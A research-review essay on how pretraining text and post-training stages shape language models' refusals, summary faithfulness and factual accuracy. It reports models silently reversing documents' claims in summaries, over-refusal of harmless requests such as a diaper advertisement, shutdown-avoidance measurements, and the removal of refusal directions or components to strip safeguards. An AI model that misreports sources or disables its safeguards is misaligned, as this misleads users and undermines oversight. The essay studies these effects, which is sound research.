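Refusals are an easily detected sign of assistant-like behavior in a base model. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", and also checked the answers by eye. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests.

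Every prompt presented the request as part of a conversation, but the format differed between models.

| Base model | Format of the prompt | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Qwen's official chat template | Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma's template with altered speaker labels, including "assistant" instead of "model" | Gemma 2 9B IT |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Plain-text labels for a user and an assistant | Vicuna 7B v1.1 |

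The researchers changed Gemma's template because the base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given the official template. For LLaMA, they left out Vicuna's usual system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, because it might have encouraged refusals. They warn that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a base model's answers, so the 48% is only a rough figure.

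One explanation is that these base models learned refusals from assistant text in their pretraining data. Another is that the prompt makes a refusal likely, because a refusal is a plausible next line in a document where somebody asks an assistant for help with a crime. A commenter on the study suggested that a base model would predict much less scrupulous replies from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

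The two newer models provide the best evidence that base models have learned from assistant text. Many of their refusals closely resembled those of chat models. Kissane and colleagues calculated a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, as it does in chat models, and the direction transferred between the base and chat versions.

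LLaMA 1 is a useful comparison because its developers collected its web text before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralizing. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop LLaMA 1's refusals. These results fit the idea that later base models learned a chatbot's way of refusing. But LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the request, so it may have behaved differently because it was a weaker model.

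A follow-up test in the comments strongly supports the prompt explanation. Pythia 12B was trained on the Pile, a collection of text from 2020, so it can't have read any ChatGPT answers. It refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt had only plain user and assistant labels. With the same weights and Vicuna's system prompt added, it refused 100%, although in many of these answers it said that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

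The prompt therefore seems enough to explain why a base model refuses at all, while assistant text in the pretraining data better explains why newer base models refuse so much like chatbots. If the prompt causes the caution, researchers measuring facts can avoid most of it by asking the base model to complete a sentence that mentions no assistant, but changing the prompt may not remove caution the model learned in pretraining.

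Later work traced refusal in base models to a small set of internal components, whatever its origin. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeEvo* that the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B refused 48%, 35% and 16% of the harmful requests in one test set. Switching off the components they identified as responsible, fewer than 1% of the total, eliminated these refusals. On a second test set, the same change raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 answered from 48% to 91%, while switching off an equal number of random components had a much smaller effect.

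A base model that learned a chatbot's refusals may also have learned to hedge and soften figures as the chatbot does, but none of these experiments tested for that.

### Pretraining designed for safety

Some developers also change the pretraining text for safety. A commenter on the refusal experiment cites Google's report on Gemma 2, which describes filtering the pretraining data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Tencent's *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) describes handling harmful data and adding synthetic instructions with expert-style answers. Companies rarely publish a version of the same model without such changes, so outsiders can't measure their effects.

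In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They rated the harmfulness of web text from 0 to 5, using a post-trained Qwen model and a classifier trained on ratings from an OpenAI model. They then made four main changes to the pretraining data.

1. They had a Llama model rewrite text rated 1 to 3 in a more careful and educational style, such as a classroom lesson or a podcast.
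2. They turned the most harmful text, rated 4 or 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why.
3. They turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson.
4. They inserted a warning marker throughout unsafe passages, so that the model would learn to tell them from safe ones.

Before any post-training, the ordinary base model completed 44% of harmful prompts in a harmful way, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model. After both models received ordinary safety tuning, their rates were close to zero. Further training on school mathematics raised the rates again, to 38.8% for the ordinary model and about 8% for the safety-pretrained one.

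The next table shows the effect of adding the data changes step by step, without the warning marker. The harmful-answer rates were measured after the mathematics training. TriviaQA tests recall of general knowledge.

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers | Average of nine benchmarks | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% | 27.1% |
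| With rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% | 28.7% |
| With refusals and moral lessons added | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, perhaps because it never learned to recognize harmful material. The average benchmark score barely changed, so the safer data did no general damage. The TriviaQA score fell by only 1.9 points, mostly when the rewritten text was added. The MMLU scores are too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show much.

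None of these benchmarks focuses on sensitive facts, the facts that rewriting is most likely to affect. Maini and colleagues wanted the rewrites to keep the facts, and they print an example based on a page about a postcard of a lynching. The original gives the place (Duluth, Minnesota), the year (1920) and the number of victims. The rewrite is a conversation between a child and a parent, and its printed opening contains none of these details. The parent connects lynching with racism and "a lack of understanding and respect". A model trained only on that opening would learn less about what happened.

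Later studies confirm that safety training can take effect this early. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text cut a base model's rate of harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% with a variant of the method. It also gives two examples of Maini and colleagues' model refusing harmless requests, including one for a diaper advertisement. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that starting such changes earlier in pretraining made it easier to distinguish safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations.

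### The direction of the error

Let *R* be the answer that a base model would have given if its pretraining data had contained no assistant text and its developers had made no changes for safety. The final error then has three parts:

P − t = (R − t) + (B − R) + (P − B).

The usual comparison combines the first two parts into *B* − *t* and treats them as the effect of raw text. But *B* − *R* comes from assistant-style and safety-minded data, so a measure of the overall effect of trying to make models safe and helpful should include it with post-training, giving *P* − *R*.

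Suppose again that men make up 88% of an occupation.

| Invented case | R | B | P | B − t | R − t | P − B | P − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant text softens the figure | 86% | 80% | 74% | −8 | −2 | −6 | −12 |
| Synthetic text corrects the figure | 80% | 86% | 78% | −2 | −8 | −8 | −2 |

In the first case, someone using the usual comparison would attribute 8 points of error to raw text and 6 to post-training. But raw text caused only 2 points, and assistant-style training before and during post-training caused the other 12. *P* − *B* understates the effect of assistant-style training whenever the base model already has part of the same distortion.

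The second case shows that the error can go in the opposite direction, because accurate synthetic text brought the base model closer to the truth and hid most of the error that raw text would have caused. This could well happen with ordinary facts. In a test during Olmo 3's development, adding instruction data and written-out reasoning to the midtraining mix raised the base model's scores on every group of benchmarks, including question answering.

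There is good evidence that *P* − *B* can be much too small for behavior that developers deliberately train. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in what it said about AI. One model's data included about 1% extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then gave all the models identical post-training and measured how often each model chose a harmful action, such as avoiding shutdown.

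| Pretraining data | Base | Post-trained | P − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% | −11 pp |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 9% | 0 pp |

The post-trained figures come from tests with a system prompt that asks for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, so the comparison between the two stages is inexact. Even so, the second model's final rate is 36 points below that of the ordinary base model, and the whole difference arose before post-training. Someone who had only the second model would miss this and conclude that training it to behave well had no effect. The same post-training left the ordinary model at 34%, so it was no substitute for the earlier documents.

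A small *P* − *B* in a recent model is therefore weaker evidence than in an older one against the first view, that post-training distorts the answers. But a slant in a base model need not come from assistants. The Pile dates from 2020, and *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found about 2.5 left-leaning documents in it for every right-leaning one.

### What an outsider can check

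The simplest check is the date of the pretraining data. A model whose web text ends before November 2022 can't have learned from ChatGPT's answers. The release date is a poorer guide, because a model's sources may end at different times. For example, Olmo 3's Wikipedia text ends in March 2023, but one of its web crawls continued until June 2025. Newer models also don't always refuse more often. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 refused less often than the older Llama 3.

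Developers' reports can show whether they deliberately added assistant-style data. The relevant passages cover synthetic data, quality filters and the last stage of pretraining, which developers may call midtraining, annealing or cooldown. A developer may have used instruction data even if the report doesn't mention it.

A few developers publish their training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's output and its training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents from pretraining, midtraining and post-training. A researcher could use it to check whether a softened claim appears in the data, and at which stage. But the tool can't find paraphrases, and like any corpus tracing, it can only suggest a source.

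Older base models such as LLaMA 1 and Pythia can roughly stand in for *R*. Researchers would need to ask about facts that haven't changed since those models were trained and that the models learned well enough to state. If the older models give the true figure and several newer base models all understate it, assistant text in the newer models' training data is a plausible cause. But the comparison can't establish this, because the newer models also differ in size, design and the rest of their data.

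Intermediate checkpoints allow a cleaner test. The Allen Institute publishes a checkpoint of Olmo 3 from before midtraining, so researchers can prompt it and the finished base model for the same statistics. Any difference in their answers comes from the later stages of pretraining, which include synthetic and instruction data. This test can't detect the effect of chatbot text that was already in the first 5.9 trillion tokens, or the effect of the filter that favored pages resembling such text.

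## Whether safety data or another part of post-training causes the shift

Even with a clean base model and a fair prompt, *P* − *B* can't show how much of a shift comes from safety data. The direct test is to repeat the post-training without that data.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a behavior close to factual distortion. They tested whether a model accurately reports a document's claim when the claim conflicts with what the model would otherwise say. Removing the safety data from post-training made the model more faithful on sensitive topics, but most of the problem remained.

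### How FaithConflict works

Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which averages 264 words and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. Only the claim differs. The confirming version makes a claim that agrees with what models have learned, such as that mRNA vaccines do not alter DNA, while the opposing version makes one that conflicts with it, such as that COVID-19 vaccines permanently alter human DNA. The model has to summarize each document in one sentence.

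A second language model, the judge, compares the summary with the document and gives it one of eight labels. The two faithful labels are for summaries that report the claim unchanged and summaries that report it but add a clearly separate note that it may be wrong. The other six cover hedging (such as changing "confirmed" to "claims"), inserting a judgment such as "falsely", appending a correction, treating the document as fiction, refusing, and reversing the claim without telling the reader. In a check of 100 summaries, the judge's verdict on whether each was faithful always matched the majority view of five human annotators.

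The main measure is

FaithGap = (% of confirming documents summarized faithfully) − (% of opposing documents summarized faithfully).

Subtracting the two removes ordinary summarizing mistakes, which should affect both versions equally. The topics fall into three groups.

| Group | Pairs | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 386 | Health and scientific misinformation, stereotypes about social groups |
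| Capability | 248 | Plain factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, and wrong mathematics |
| Subjective | 306 | Contested history and morals, political positions, open scientific questions |

The subjective topics are a control. Zahraei and colleagues expected models to have no firm answers on them, so neither version of a document should conflict much with what a model has learned. If the templates or the judge produced the gap, it should appear on these topics too. On the subjective topics, the gap was within 4 percentage points of zero for all 22 models and checkpoints tested with the standard prompt, but it averaged 30.7 points on safety topics and 16.8 on capability topics.

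The control group isn't entirely neutral. Its opposing claims include that slavery in the American South provided enslaved people with food, shelter and protection, and that people exaggerate the Armenian genocide for political purposes. Models probably have firm answers to both. The near-zero gap is therefore good evidence that the templates don't create the effect, but weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the effect requires a confident belief.

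A wrong integral is not sensitive, so the gap on the capability topics reflects a general tendency to correct false claims, which could exist without any safety training.

### The gap after each stage of training

The Allen Institute publishes versions of its Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models from each stage of post-training, so Zahraei and colleagues could track how the gap developed.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
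|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap in faithfulness between summaries of confirming and opposing documents at least doubled during DPO in every model, and RLVR never brought it back to its earlier level. In Tülu 3 70B, the share of faithful summaries fell from 92.9% to 65.5% for opposing documents but stayed at about 97% for confirming ones, so the model had not become worse at summarizing in general.

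DPO also changed how this model failed. These are its summaries of all 940 opposing documents.

| Summary | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 92.9% | 65.5% |
| Hedged | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Added a judgment or correction | 0.8% | 6.9% |
| Silently reversed the claim | 2.8% | 23.9% |

After SFT, about half of the unfaithful summaries hedged, which a careful reader might notice. After DPO, only about a tenth did, and most of the rest reversed the claim without any sign of the change. On safety topics alone, these silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Hedging was about as common overall as before, and its share of unfaithful summaries fell because DPO added many reversals, although Zahraei and colleagues write that DPO trains away the hedges.

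One document concluded that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous to others. GPT-4o reversed this conclusion, summarizing the document as research that found no empirical evidence for the claim, despite a prompt to report only what the document stated.

But how much of the gap appeared during DPO depends on the task. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test with three other tasks: answering a question about the study's conclusion, choosing whether the document supports the claim, and copying out the conclusion. The next table, calculated from their results, shows how many points the gap grew or shrank between SFT and DPO.

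| Model | Summary | Question | Forced choice | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | +19.8 | −3.1 | +3.2 | +10.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B | +27.0 | +22.1 | +3.4 | +1.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | +6.3 | +3.3 | +4.4 | −2.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | +12.4 | +11.0 | +19.1 | −0.6 |

On the forced choice, Tülu 3 70B already had a gap of 34.1 points after SFT, and DPO raised it only to 37.5. Tülu 3 8B had a gap of 26.3 points on the question task after SFT, and the gap then fell slightly. Much of the tendency was therefore present in the Tülu models before DPO, but their summaries hardly showed it at that stage, so looking only at the summaries would overstate DPO's effect.

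None of these figures is a *P* − *B*, because they all start after SFT. The base model enters the study only through preference scores, a version of the method that scores fixed answers instead of asking for new ones. The researchers took 128 summaries of each document from the final Olmo 3 7B Instruct model and sorted them into faithful and unfaithful. For a summary *y* of a document *x*, with |*y*| tokens, each checkpoint's score was

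(1/|y|) × [log p(y given x) − log p(y)],

which measures how much more probable the document makes the summary. They then counted how often a faithful summary outscored an unfaithful one.

On safety topics, the final model preferred faithful summaries less often than the base model did, and the preference dipped sharply at DPO. On the other two groups of topics, the final model preferred them more often than the base model did. This is consistent with post-training doing damage specifically on sensitive topics. But every checkpoint still preferred the faithful summaries more than half the time, and the final model wrote all the summaries, so the comparison doesn't show how faithfully the base model would have summarized the documents itself.

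### Retraining without the safety data

For the main experiment, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models from the Llama 3.1 8B base model with Tülu 3's data and methods. They ran SFT and DPO once on the full data and once on a filtered version. For the filtered version, they used another model to check every conversation and flag answers that contained refusals, warnings, moral or policy reasoning, or softened content. They kept only the conversations that the model confidently classified as free of these, then repeated some at random to restore the original amount of data, so both runs had the same number of training steps.

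The filter removed a lot of safety training. After DPO, the model's average score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. Its general ability score also fell, from 64.3 to 59.1, so the filter removed some useful material as well. The FaithGap changed as follows.

| Topics | SFT, full data | SFT, filtered | DPO, full data | DPO, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 17.1 | 14.9 | 40.4 | 32.9 |
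| Capability | 10.0 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Subjective | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| All | 9.7 | 8.7 | 21.8 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data cut the final gap on safety topics from 40.4 points to 32.9, so safety data accounts for some of the gap. Most of the gap has another source. Without the safety data, about four-fifths of the gap remained on safety topics, and about 93% remained over all topics (20.2 of 21.8 points).

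The overall gap changed so little partly because the groups moved in opposite directions. Weighted by the number of documents, the safety topics lowered the gap by 3.1 points, while the capability topics raised it by 1.1 and the subjective topics by 0.4, for a net fall of 1.6. Readers need both the top and bottom rows to see that safety data had an effect and how much of the gap remained.

DPO also widened the gap without the safety data. On safety topics, the gap grew by 23.3 points during DPO with the full data and by 18.0 points without the safety data, so the remaining examples produced more than three-quarters of the growth. This is a problem for Zahraei and colleagues' explanation that the preference data marks faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answers. Such pairs may well explain part of the effect, but the filter should have removed them.

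A preference for true statements could explain some of the rest. Zahraei and colleagues gave pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses to a reward model released with Tülu 3. For plain factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, the unfaithful response scored higher in about 77% of pairs. For health misinformation the two were even, and for subjective topics the faithful response scored higher in 97% of pairs. A model trained on such scores might learn to contradict a false document even on a subject with no safety risk. But the trained models also had a gap on wrong mathematics, where the reward model strongly favored faithful reports, so a preference for true statements can't be the whole explanation.

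The 7.5-point figure is a rough estimate. With 386 documents, the margin of error on a single rate near 60% is about 5 points, and the researchers report one model for each condition, so some of the difference could come from chance in training. In a separate version of Tülu 3 8B that the Allen Institute put through SFT without safety data, the gap on safety topics was 2.3 points smaller than in the ordinary version, close to the 2.2-point reduction in the retraining experiment. But on capability topics, the gap fell from 6.1 points to zero in the Allen Institute's model and barely changed in the retrained one.

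The filter may also have left some of safety training's influence in place. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, an informal research update from its interpretability team, reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly, and the trait can survive after the obvious examples are gone. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the examples that Zahraei and colleagues removed, and the total effect of safety training could be larger.

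They also tried changing the preference data instead of removing some of it. Starting from the published SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, they ran DPO on 1,119 pairs in which the better answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points of the standard DPO model under the same prompt. The SFT model had started at 6.3, so the gap still grew even though the training explicitly rewarded faithful summaries. It grew much less than with standard DPO, perhaps partly because such a small dataset changes a model less. The researchers did not test whether the new model had become less safe or less capable.

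### Faithfulness to a document and factual accuracy

A summary can misrepresent a document and still make a true claim about the world, as when a document concludes that the Earth is flat and the summary reverses that conclusion. Most of the opposing claims in the safety and capability groups are false or crude stereotypes, so a larger FaithGap can accompany more accurate statements about the world. FaithGap therefore can't stand in for *P* − *t*, the error in an assistant's answer to a factual question.

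The experiment is still relevant to factual distortion because it shows that post-training can make a model replace information in its prompt without giving any sign of having done so. If a user asked for a summary of an official table of arrest rates, and the model treated an unwelcome but true figure as it treats false claims, the summary would directly distort the facts. FaithConflict does not include such cases. Models have learned to reject the opposing claims it uses, and may well treat a true statistic differently.

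The style of the source matters too. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. With the standard prompt, 37% to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, and hedging was the most common failure. Only 2 of the 4,592 responses in the whole experiment silently reversed the claim. The posts assert their claims less forcefully than the templates do, which is probably why the models softened them instead of reversing them. The 46.9% rate of silent reversal therefore applies to confident, official-looking documents and doesn't show how often users encounter silent reversal.

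### Why *Value Drifts* points to SFT

*Value Drifts* places most of the change at SFT, which seems to contradict the jump at DPO. The study tracked opinions on 11 topics, such as immigration and climate change, with 550 questions that have no factual answer. Base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families answered the questions repeatedly during post-training, and GPT-4o classified their answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

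The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data largely determined the opinions the models expressed. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions, 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points and barely raised its share of neutral ones.

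DPO on a popular preference dataset then changed the share of any stance by at most 13 points on the three topics for which the study gives figures. Other methods sometimes had larger effects. SimPO, a variant that uses no reference model, raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

Both sets of results can hold because of how DPO learns. For each pair of answers it increases

log [new p(preferred) / old p(preferred)] − log [new p(rejected) / old p(rejected)],

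where the old probabilities come from the reference model. If both answers support immigration, making the model more supportive raises both terms by about the same amount, and the difference between them hardly changes. Such a pair gives the model little reason to change its opinion. The preferred answers in standard datasets mostly differ from the rejected ones in length, tone or style.

*Value Drifts* tested this explanation with 9,453 prompts, each paired with two answers that took opposite sides. When the preferred answers were supportive, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, did not raise it at all, because its penalty kept the model close to the SFT version. Preference optimization can therefore produce a large shift when the preferred and rejected answers take opposite sides, but the size of the shift depends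 on the algorithm.

The preferred and rejected answers in Tülu 3's preference data could differ in how they treat false or offensive claims, but show no similar difference in political opinions. DPO hardly changed the gap on FaithConflict's subjective topics, which are the closest to the questions in *Value Drifts*. But Zahraei and colleagues did not count how often the preferred answer in Tülu 3's data corrects a claim that the rejected one repeats, so this explanation is still untested.

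The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. In the retrained model, SFT alone produced 9.7 of the final 21.8 points, or about 44%. Zahraei and colleagues describe DPO as the stage that amplifies the effect most, not as its only cause.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* supports the emphasis on SFT. The interpretability team applied only SFT to the purely pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models closely resembled the finished products on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks, so the later stages added little to these behaviors. The team did not expect this result and warns against applying it to other model families, and it did not test factual accuracy.

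Even if a slant clearly entered at SFT, it could have originated in preference optimization, because the SFT answers may come from another model that had already been through preference training. WildChat's answers, for example, came from GPT-3.5, which had already gone through RLHF, and *Value Drifts* suggests that this is why models trained on WildChat became so neutral.

### Unfamiliar facts in the training data

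Post-training can also damage factual knowledge through examples unrelated to safety. The best evidence comes from Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They asked Qwen2.5 1.5B simple questions, such as the capital of a country, using several different sets of worked examples for each. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other known facts held out of the training.

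| Training | Unknown facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts, updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Accuracy on the other known facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it memorized the unfamiliar facts. It did not fall when the training data contained only known facts, so the unfamiliar facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. The last row supports this conclusion. When training could change only the attention layers, which pass information between words, the model learned almost none of the unfamiliar facts and kept nearly all of the known ones.

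The new facts seem to interfere with similar old ones. When the researchers taught the model invented facts about cities with realistic names, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the names with random codes, even a million new facts caused almost no mistakes.

A more ordinary dataset had a smaller effect. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same base model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, which contains facts only incidentally. Accuracy on the factual test questions rose from 82.0% to a peak of 86.9%, then fell to 79.5% by the end of training. Training first helped the model give answers it already knew, then made it lose some of them. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show a loss of 2.5 points instead of the 7.4-point fall from the peak, because the early improvement in format offset most of that fall.

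Preference optimization can do more harm. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write short biographies, a task with little or no safety content. They checked each statement against Wikipedia and calculated the percentage that was correct. The model wrote some of the training biographies on its own and others with access to a search tool. Those written with the search tool were much more accurate.

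| Model | Correct statements | Errors per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| Base model with search | 55.4% | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 21.8 |
| SFT on the search-assisted biographies | 35.7% | 23.7 |
| DPO, more accurate of its own biographies preferred | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| DPO, search-assisted biographies preferred to its own | 23.5% | 34.9 |

In the last row, the preferred biographies were far more accurate than the rejected ones, yet the training cut the model's accuracy from 39.1% to 23.5%. The model apparently learned to write in the detailed style of a system that can look things up, without having the facts. One argument for expecting post-training to preserve factual accuracy is that raters can check a statistic and reward the correct one. This result weakens that argument, because rewarding correct answers helps only if the model already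 knows the facts in them.

Lin and colleagues found a related problem in general assistant training. Reward models tend to give higher scores to longer, more detailed answers, which give the model more chances to state something false. They trained Llama 2 70B on its own answers to factual questions and added a separate reward for accuracy. The share of correct statements in its biographies was 5.6 percentage points higher than after standard training, and the model was about as helpful.

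These results concern random error more than slant. Interference between facts should cause errors in many directions, unless the new facts are slanted, and should affect dull subjects as much as sensitive ones. If a post-trained model has become equally inaccurate about town populations and crime statistics, unfamiliar facts are therefore the likelier explanation. If its errors are concentrated on sensitive subjects and mostly go in the same direction, safety data or the raters' preferences are more plausible causes.

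### Reward models that lean left

A slant in one direction could come from the reward model, not necessarily from efforts to make the assistant safe. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

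Ordinary preference data mixes helpfulness, harmlessness and truth, so any of them might have caused the lean. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models on truth alone, using three sizes of the Pythia base model and four datasets of correct and incorrect answers. The datasets covered science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. Eleven of the 12 resulting models still favored the left-leaning statements, and the larger models usually leaned further.

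Political content in the truth datasets could have caused the lean, so the researchers removed what they found before training, which was about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared superficial features, such as the word "not", by training a very simple model that used only short runs of words. This model reproduced the lean on only one of the four datasets, the everyday facts, and the cause remains unknown.

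These reward models favored left-leaning statements most strongly on labor unions, but favored right-leaning ones on taxation and the death penalty. A general rule of avoiding offense would not obviously produce that pattern, and the truth datasets contained no examples written to teach such a rule.

Pretraining may be part of the cause. Pythia was trained on the Pile, whose political content leans left, and training on true statements might have strengthened existing associations. Christian and colleagues found that reward models also inherit some of their base models' values. They cite an earlier analysis of ten leading reward models, in which the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how much the models' word rankings differed.

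Fulay and colleagues did not use their reward models to train an assistant, and the statements they scored express political positions. A reward model that gives pro-union statements higher scores might still score the correct unemployment rate above a wrong one. To connect this political lean to factual distortion, researchers would need to score true and false figures on the same topics and check whether the reward model gives higher scores to false figures that suit one side.

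## Whether post-training moves answers away from the facts

Post-training can change a model's opinions, tone and summaries without making its factual answers less accurate. To find out whether accuracy suffers, researchers have to check the answers of both the base and post-trained models against an outside record, such as official statistics or an answer key. Relatively few studies do this, and their results conflict.

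### Fictional workers and the real workforce

Occupations are a good subject for such a test because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of women in each one every year. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compared the bureau's 2025 figures with stories that Olmo 3 7B wrote as a base model and after each stage of post-training (SFT, DPO and RLVR).

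The study covered 15 occupations, from carpenter and mechanic to nurse and secretary. Each prompt asked for a story of up to 300 words about someone in that job, with or without a university education, and left details such as name, gender and ethnicity to the model. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 20 times at each of four levels of randomness, for a total of 9,600 stories. Another language model labeled each main character as male, female or neither. On a separate set of stories whose prompts stated the gender, 90.5% of its labels were correct and 5.5% gave the other gender.

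The base model already overrepresented women relative to their share of the workforce in nearly all of the 84 candidate occupations from which the researchers chose the 15. Post-training raised the odds of a female character further.

| Checkpoint | Odds compared with the base model | 95% interval | Share of women if the base model's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 | about 70% |
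| After DPO | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 | about 73% |
| After RLVR | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 | about 76% |

The odds are the number of stories about women divided by the number about men. A base model that writes about women half the time has odds of 1, and multiplying by 3.14 gives 3.14 women for every man, or about 76% women. The same multiplication changes the share less near the extremes, raising 10% to about 26% and 90% to about 97%.

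The increase over the base model is well supported, since none of the three intervals includes 1, which would mean no change. The steady climb from one stage to the next is much less certain, because the intervals overlap heavily and each checkpoint was compared with the base model instead of the checkpoint before it. SFT may have caused nearly all of the shift.

In most of these occupations, the base model already overstates the share of women and post-training raises it further, which widens the gap with the statistics. The exceptions are the most heavily male occupations, where the models do not overstate the share of women and the same shift could bring a model closer to the statistics. Suppose women hold 4% of the jobs in some trade and a base model writes about a woman in 1% of its stories. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise that to about 3%.

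Post-training led the model to write about more women overall, but it did not remove the gender stereotypes about jobs that the base model had learned. Across the four checkpoints, the odds of a female character were more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter.

The base model's starting point is surprising because Thaler and colleagues found the opposite in the older OLMo 7B: its base model exaggerated the male majority in its training text. The difference may come from the prompts. Thaler and colleagues mostly asked the model to continue a sentence about a typical day, while Gadhia and colleagues asked for a personal story and mentioned gender as a detail to fill in. The difference may also come from the assistant-style text in Olmo 3's midtraining, which would mean the base model had already learned some assistant-like behavior. Running the same prompts on the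 checkpoint from before midtraining would help distinguish these explanations.

### Where the shift towards women came from

Olmo 3's post-training data is public, so Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the SFT dataset. They counted words such as "she", "mother" and "Mrs" and their male counterparts. Female words were 7.7% more common, making up about 52% of the total. This imbalance is far too small to explain odds that more than doubled. Among mentions of the 15 occupations, most of the people were men, so a model that copied those mentions would have shifted toward men.

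This rules out the simplest explanation, but the SFT data could still be the cause. The researchers labeled the gender of the people in those occupations using the users' messages, while SFT trains a model to imitate the assistant's answers. If the answers contain many invented characters who are women, this check would miss them. The Instruct model also went through an earlier round of SFT on written-out reasoning, and the word counts do not cover that data.

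The prompts could also account for some of the shift. The post-trained checkpoints received an instruction to write a story, while the base model received a first-person description of the task, followed by the opening words "The carpenter is" or the equivalent for another job. The large difference between the base and SFT models could therefore reflect the change of prompt as well as the change of weights. Comparisons among the three post-trained checkpoints are fairer because they received the same prompt, but the differences among them are uncertain.

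In a second set of 9,600 stories, the prompts stated the character's gender. Post-training made the content of stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. For women, the increase was only 0.27 after SFT and was not significant after DPO or RLVR. Post-training also made stories about both genders less positive, but the drop was smaller for women. These differences in treatment are real, but they are not factual errors, because there is no official figure for how varied or positive a story about a nurse should be.

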